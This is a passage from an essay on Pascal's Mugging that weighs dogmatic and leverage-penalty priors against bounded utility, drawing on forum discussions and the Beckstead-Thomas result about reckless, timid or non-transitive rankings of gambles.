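The EA Forum post on dogmatism instead adjusts the probabilities. It distinguishes a good reason to think an act has some particular small chance of an enormous effect from the mere fact that we can't rule the effect out. A dogmatic prior still lets the agent act on the good reason. For example, your chance of deciding a close election among N voters may be about 1/N, and the effect if you do is proportional to N. With ten million voters, the penalty is only ten million to one, and evidence from polls and a published voting system can overcome it.

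This is a reasonable answer for elections. It works less well for the physicist, who has petabytes of data and a specific reason to believe her equations. If she needs evidence of a googolplex to one, distinguishing good reasons from bare possibilities doesn't help her. The post goes further for infinite stakes and allows a probability of exactly zero.

Many people will suspect motivated reasoning, since the agent adopts a belief because it dislikes the alternative's implications. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* complained, much as Mowshowitz did, that Yudkowsky adjusts the probabilities to protect his values. The commenter thought probabilities were even less open to adjustment than values, because probabilities are supposed to match the world. The commenter also considered changing the decision rule instead, to rank acts by their median outcome. But that rule ignores a 49% chance of catastrophe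 just as it ignores the Mugger.

The post's author replies that everyone already relies on a prior they can't justify. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. An agent that started by giving every sequence of 100 flips the same probability still gives heads a 50% chance on the last one. To learn from the first 99, it has to assume in advance that simple patterns are more likely, which is a form of Occam's razor. Defending Occam's razor by its past success would be circular. Perhaps we accept it because we couldn't make sensible decisions otherwise, and the author suggests accepting a dogmatic prior for the same reason.

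The analogy shows that choosing a prior partly for practical reasons isn't necessarily wrong. But Occam's razor lets an agent learn from the coin, whereas the leverage penalty stops it from learning from what it sees in the sky. A commenter also noted that usefulness is a weak defense even of Occam's razor, since an agent could favor simple hypotheses in every case but one, favor a complicated hypothesis there, and still learn just as well about everything else.

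In the discussion, the post's author went further. He was not sure that credences mean much apart from decisions, and described giving a claim probability zero as a way of deciding how to act. This view makes the prior easier to choose, but it also makes Mennen's side bet harder to avoid, because someone whose credences are only dispositions to act has to use the same number when betting on X.

The post presents the dogmatic prior as a loophole in a result by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who showed that any way of ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. To illustrate this choice, suppose you are certain to save a million lives, and can repeatedly multiply the number of lives by a thousand in return for multiplying your chance of success by 0.99. Each trade looks good, but after 10,000 of them you have a chance of about 2 × 10^−44 of saving 10^30,006 people,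 and are almost certain to save nobody.

If you prefer this last gamble to saving the original million for certain, you are reckless. If at some point you refuse to give up 1% of your chance for a thousand times as many lives, you are timid. You could also prefer each gamble to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last, but then your preferences are circular.

The result takes the probabilities as given. In the alley, the agent has to assign them itself, so a dogmatic agent can make them small enough that the reckless gambles never arise. Its author admits this wouldn't help if the agent somehow knew the probabilities for certain.

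### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility is the timid option. It places a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. For example, an agent might value saving n lives at

n × B/(n + B),

where B is the ceiling, in lives. If B is 10^11, saving a million people counts as 999,990 lives, while saving a googolplex counts as almost exactly 10^11. The agent can then use any reasonable credence without multiplying it by a googolplex.

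A standard theoretical argument for a ceiling on utility starts with a gamble that saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. A second gamble that always saves one more life is better, but its expected value is also infinite, so an agent that compares expected values must rate the two equally. The statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about rational preference, and his axioms rule out this conflict because they imply that utility is bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's better-known theorem allows unbounded utility, but it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

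One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* had a more concrete reason for a ceiling on utility. A human brain has roughly 10^10 neurons, which can be in only a finite number of states. If each neuron is either on or off and can change a thousand times a second, there are about 10^(10^22) possible lives of a century. This estimate is crude, but it is so far below a googolplex that almost all of the people the Mugger offers to save would have to be exact duplicates of one another. The commenter was not sure that duplicates mattered much.

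Others in the thread disagreed about whether duplicates count. Bostrom had argued that if an infinite universe already contains a copy of you torturing a copy of someone, and duplicates add nothing, then torturing that person here does no more harm. A reader replied that if duplicates do count in full, replacing everyone on Earth with a computer that endlessly reran one person's moment of bliss would be a great improvement. Neither conclusion is attractive, and the Mugger could also promise larger minds with room for more variety. So duplicates give some support to a ceiling on utility, but don't determine where it should be.

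How would an agent with a ceiling respond in the alley? Mennen supposed that he might give the Mugger one chance in a thousand after the sky opened, and that the chance of seeing such a thing was about one in 10^12. His credence beforehand would then be about 10^−15. With a ceiling of 10^11, and a guess of one in ten trillion for one person's influence on the physicist's vast future, the main cases come out as follows:

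| Act | Added chance of saving a googolplex people | Value with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a bare promise | 10^−15 | 0.0001 of a life |
| Paying after the sky opens | 10^−3 | 10^8 lives |
| Saying "please" under the open sky | 10^−100 | 10^−89 of a life |
| One person's influence on the dark-energy future | 10^−13 | 0.01 of a life |

Five dollars could save a thousandth of a life elsewhere, so the agent refuses at first and pays after the display. It needs no super-update, because 10^−12 × 10^−3 is 10^−15, the credence it started with, so a bookie has nothing to exploit. The agent can also still care about its dinner and the people in the next street. A second Mugger who promises the square of a googolplex has no advantage over the first.

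The physicist can believe her colleague. Her prior doesn't depend on how many people a theory would let her affect, so the odds on the equations stay at 1,000 to 1 whether or not humanity is likely to survive. The vast future gives her some reason to help prevent a disaster, but it can't outweigh everything else.

These results depend on the ceiling. At a credence of 10^−15, any ceiling above 10^12 lives makes the bare promise worth five dollars. An agent with a thousand-bit complexity penalty could use a much higher ceiling, but before it paid it would need evidence strong enough to offset the penalty. With a ceiling of 10^11 lives, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 10^287. That ceiling is roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, which is very low for anyone who cares about a future spread over galaxies.

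The commenter, probably Shulman, proposed a more flexible version. The agent would give limited weight to achieving a large share of whatever good is possible, measured on several scales. It would make no big sacrifices for such a payoff without evidence that it was available, but would give the payoff more attention if it had a lot of evidence and its other aims were fairly well satisfied. The commenter thought this would match Yudkowsky's reactions better than "jury-rigging the prior".

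The most obvious problem with a ceiling on utility is that the agent becomes nearly indifferent between very large populations. With B at 10^11, a future of 10^102 happy people counts as better than one of 10^100 by only 10^−78 of a life. The agent wouldn't pay a cent for the improvement, and would refuse it if it brought a risk of extinction above one in 10^89. Refusing a gamble looks sensible in Mennen's example, where the risk of extinction is 90%, but it looks foolish when the risk is one in 10^80.

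A ceiling on bad outcomes has the reverse effect. Suppose ten trillion people are about to suffer terribly, and the same formula, with a minus sign, measures how bad that is. The agent is offered a gamble with a 2% chance of sparing them all and a 98% chance of raising the number to 10^100. The certain outcome counts as −9.90 × 10^10 lives and the gamble as −9.80 × 10^10, so the agent accepts. The certain outcome is already so close to the worst possible score that adding more people barely lowers it.

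The value of saving a life here also comes to depend on what exists far away. If the ceiling applies to everything that exists, news of ten trillion happy people in a distant galaxy makes saving one more life here worth about 10,000 times less. *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* defends a milder dependence. If Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one, learning that a copy of Alice is safe on another planet seems a good reason to save Bob. But this reasoning doesn't extend to strangers who have nothing to do with either of them.

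The agent could instead apply the ceiling to the difference each of its acts makes. It would then ignore the distant galaxy, but its valuations would depend on how it divided its work. Saving a trillion people at once would count as saving about 9 × 10^10 lives, while saving them in ten groups of a hundred billion would count as saving 5 × 10^11.

The sequel also considers another limit, in which a fixed amount of realness or concern is divided among everyone. Suppose the total is 1 and an agent believes its own share is 10^−100. Then nobody can control more than 10^100 times the agent's share. A Mugger who claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times that share is implying that the share is far smaller than the agent believed. If the agent gives that a probability below 10^−100, it can keep its money. Mennen is more sympathetic to linear value with such a limit, but sees no strong reason to think that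 one exists in nature.

An agent might also doubt the ceiling on its utility, just as it might doubt the leverage penalty. When the commenter said that he cared less about 3↑↑↑3 simulated people than the Mugger supposed, another reader, speaking for the Mugger, asked whether he thought the probability that he *should* care that much was only 1/3↑↑↑3. On reflection, the commenter decided that he did care about simulated people almost exactly as the Mugger had assumed.

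If an agent gives linear value a 1% chance of being correct and multiplies as usual, the 3↑↑↑3 people dominate the calculation again. This assumes that bounded and linear value are measured in the same unit. A reader of Mennen's sequel doubted this, because a unit of value in a bounded theory doesn't seem to be the same sort of thing as a unit in an unbounded one. Mennen can add that under linear value the agent has no definite number to multiply by 1%, because the sums don't converge. These replies are fairly strong if the ceiling describes what the agent wants, because refusing the Mugger at every price is good evidence of that. They are weaker if the ceiling is supposed to describe what the lives are worth.
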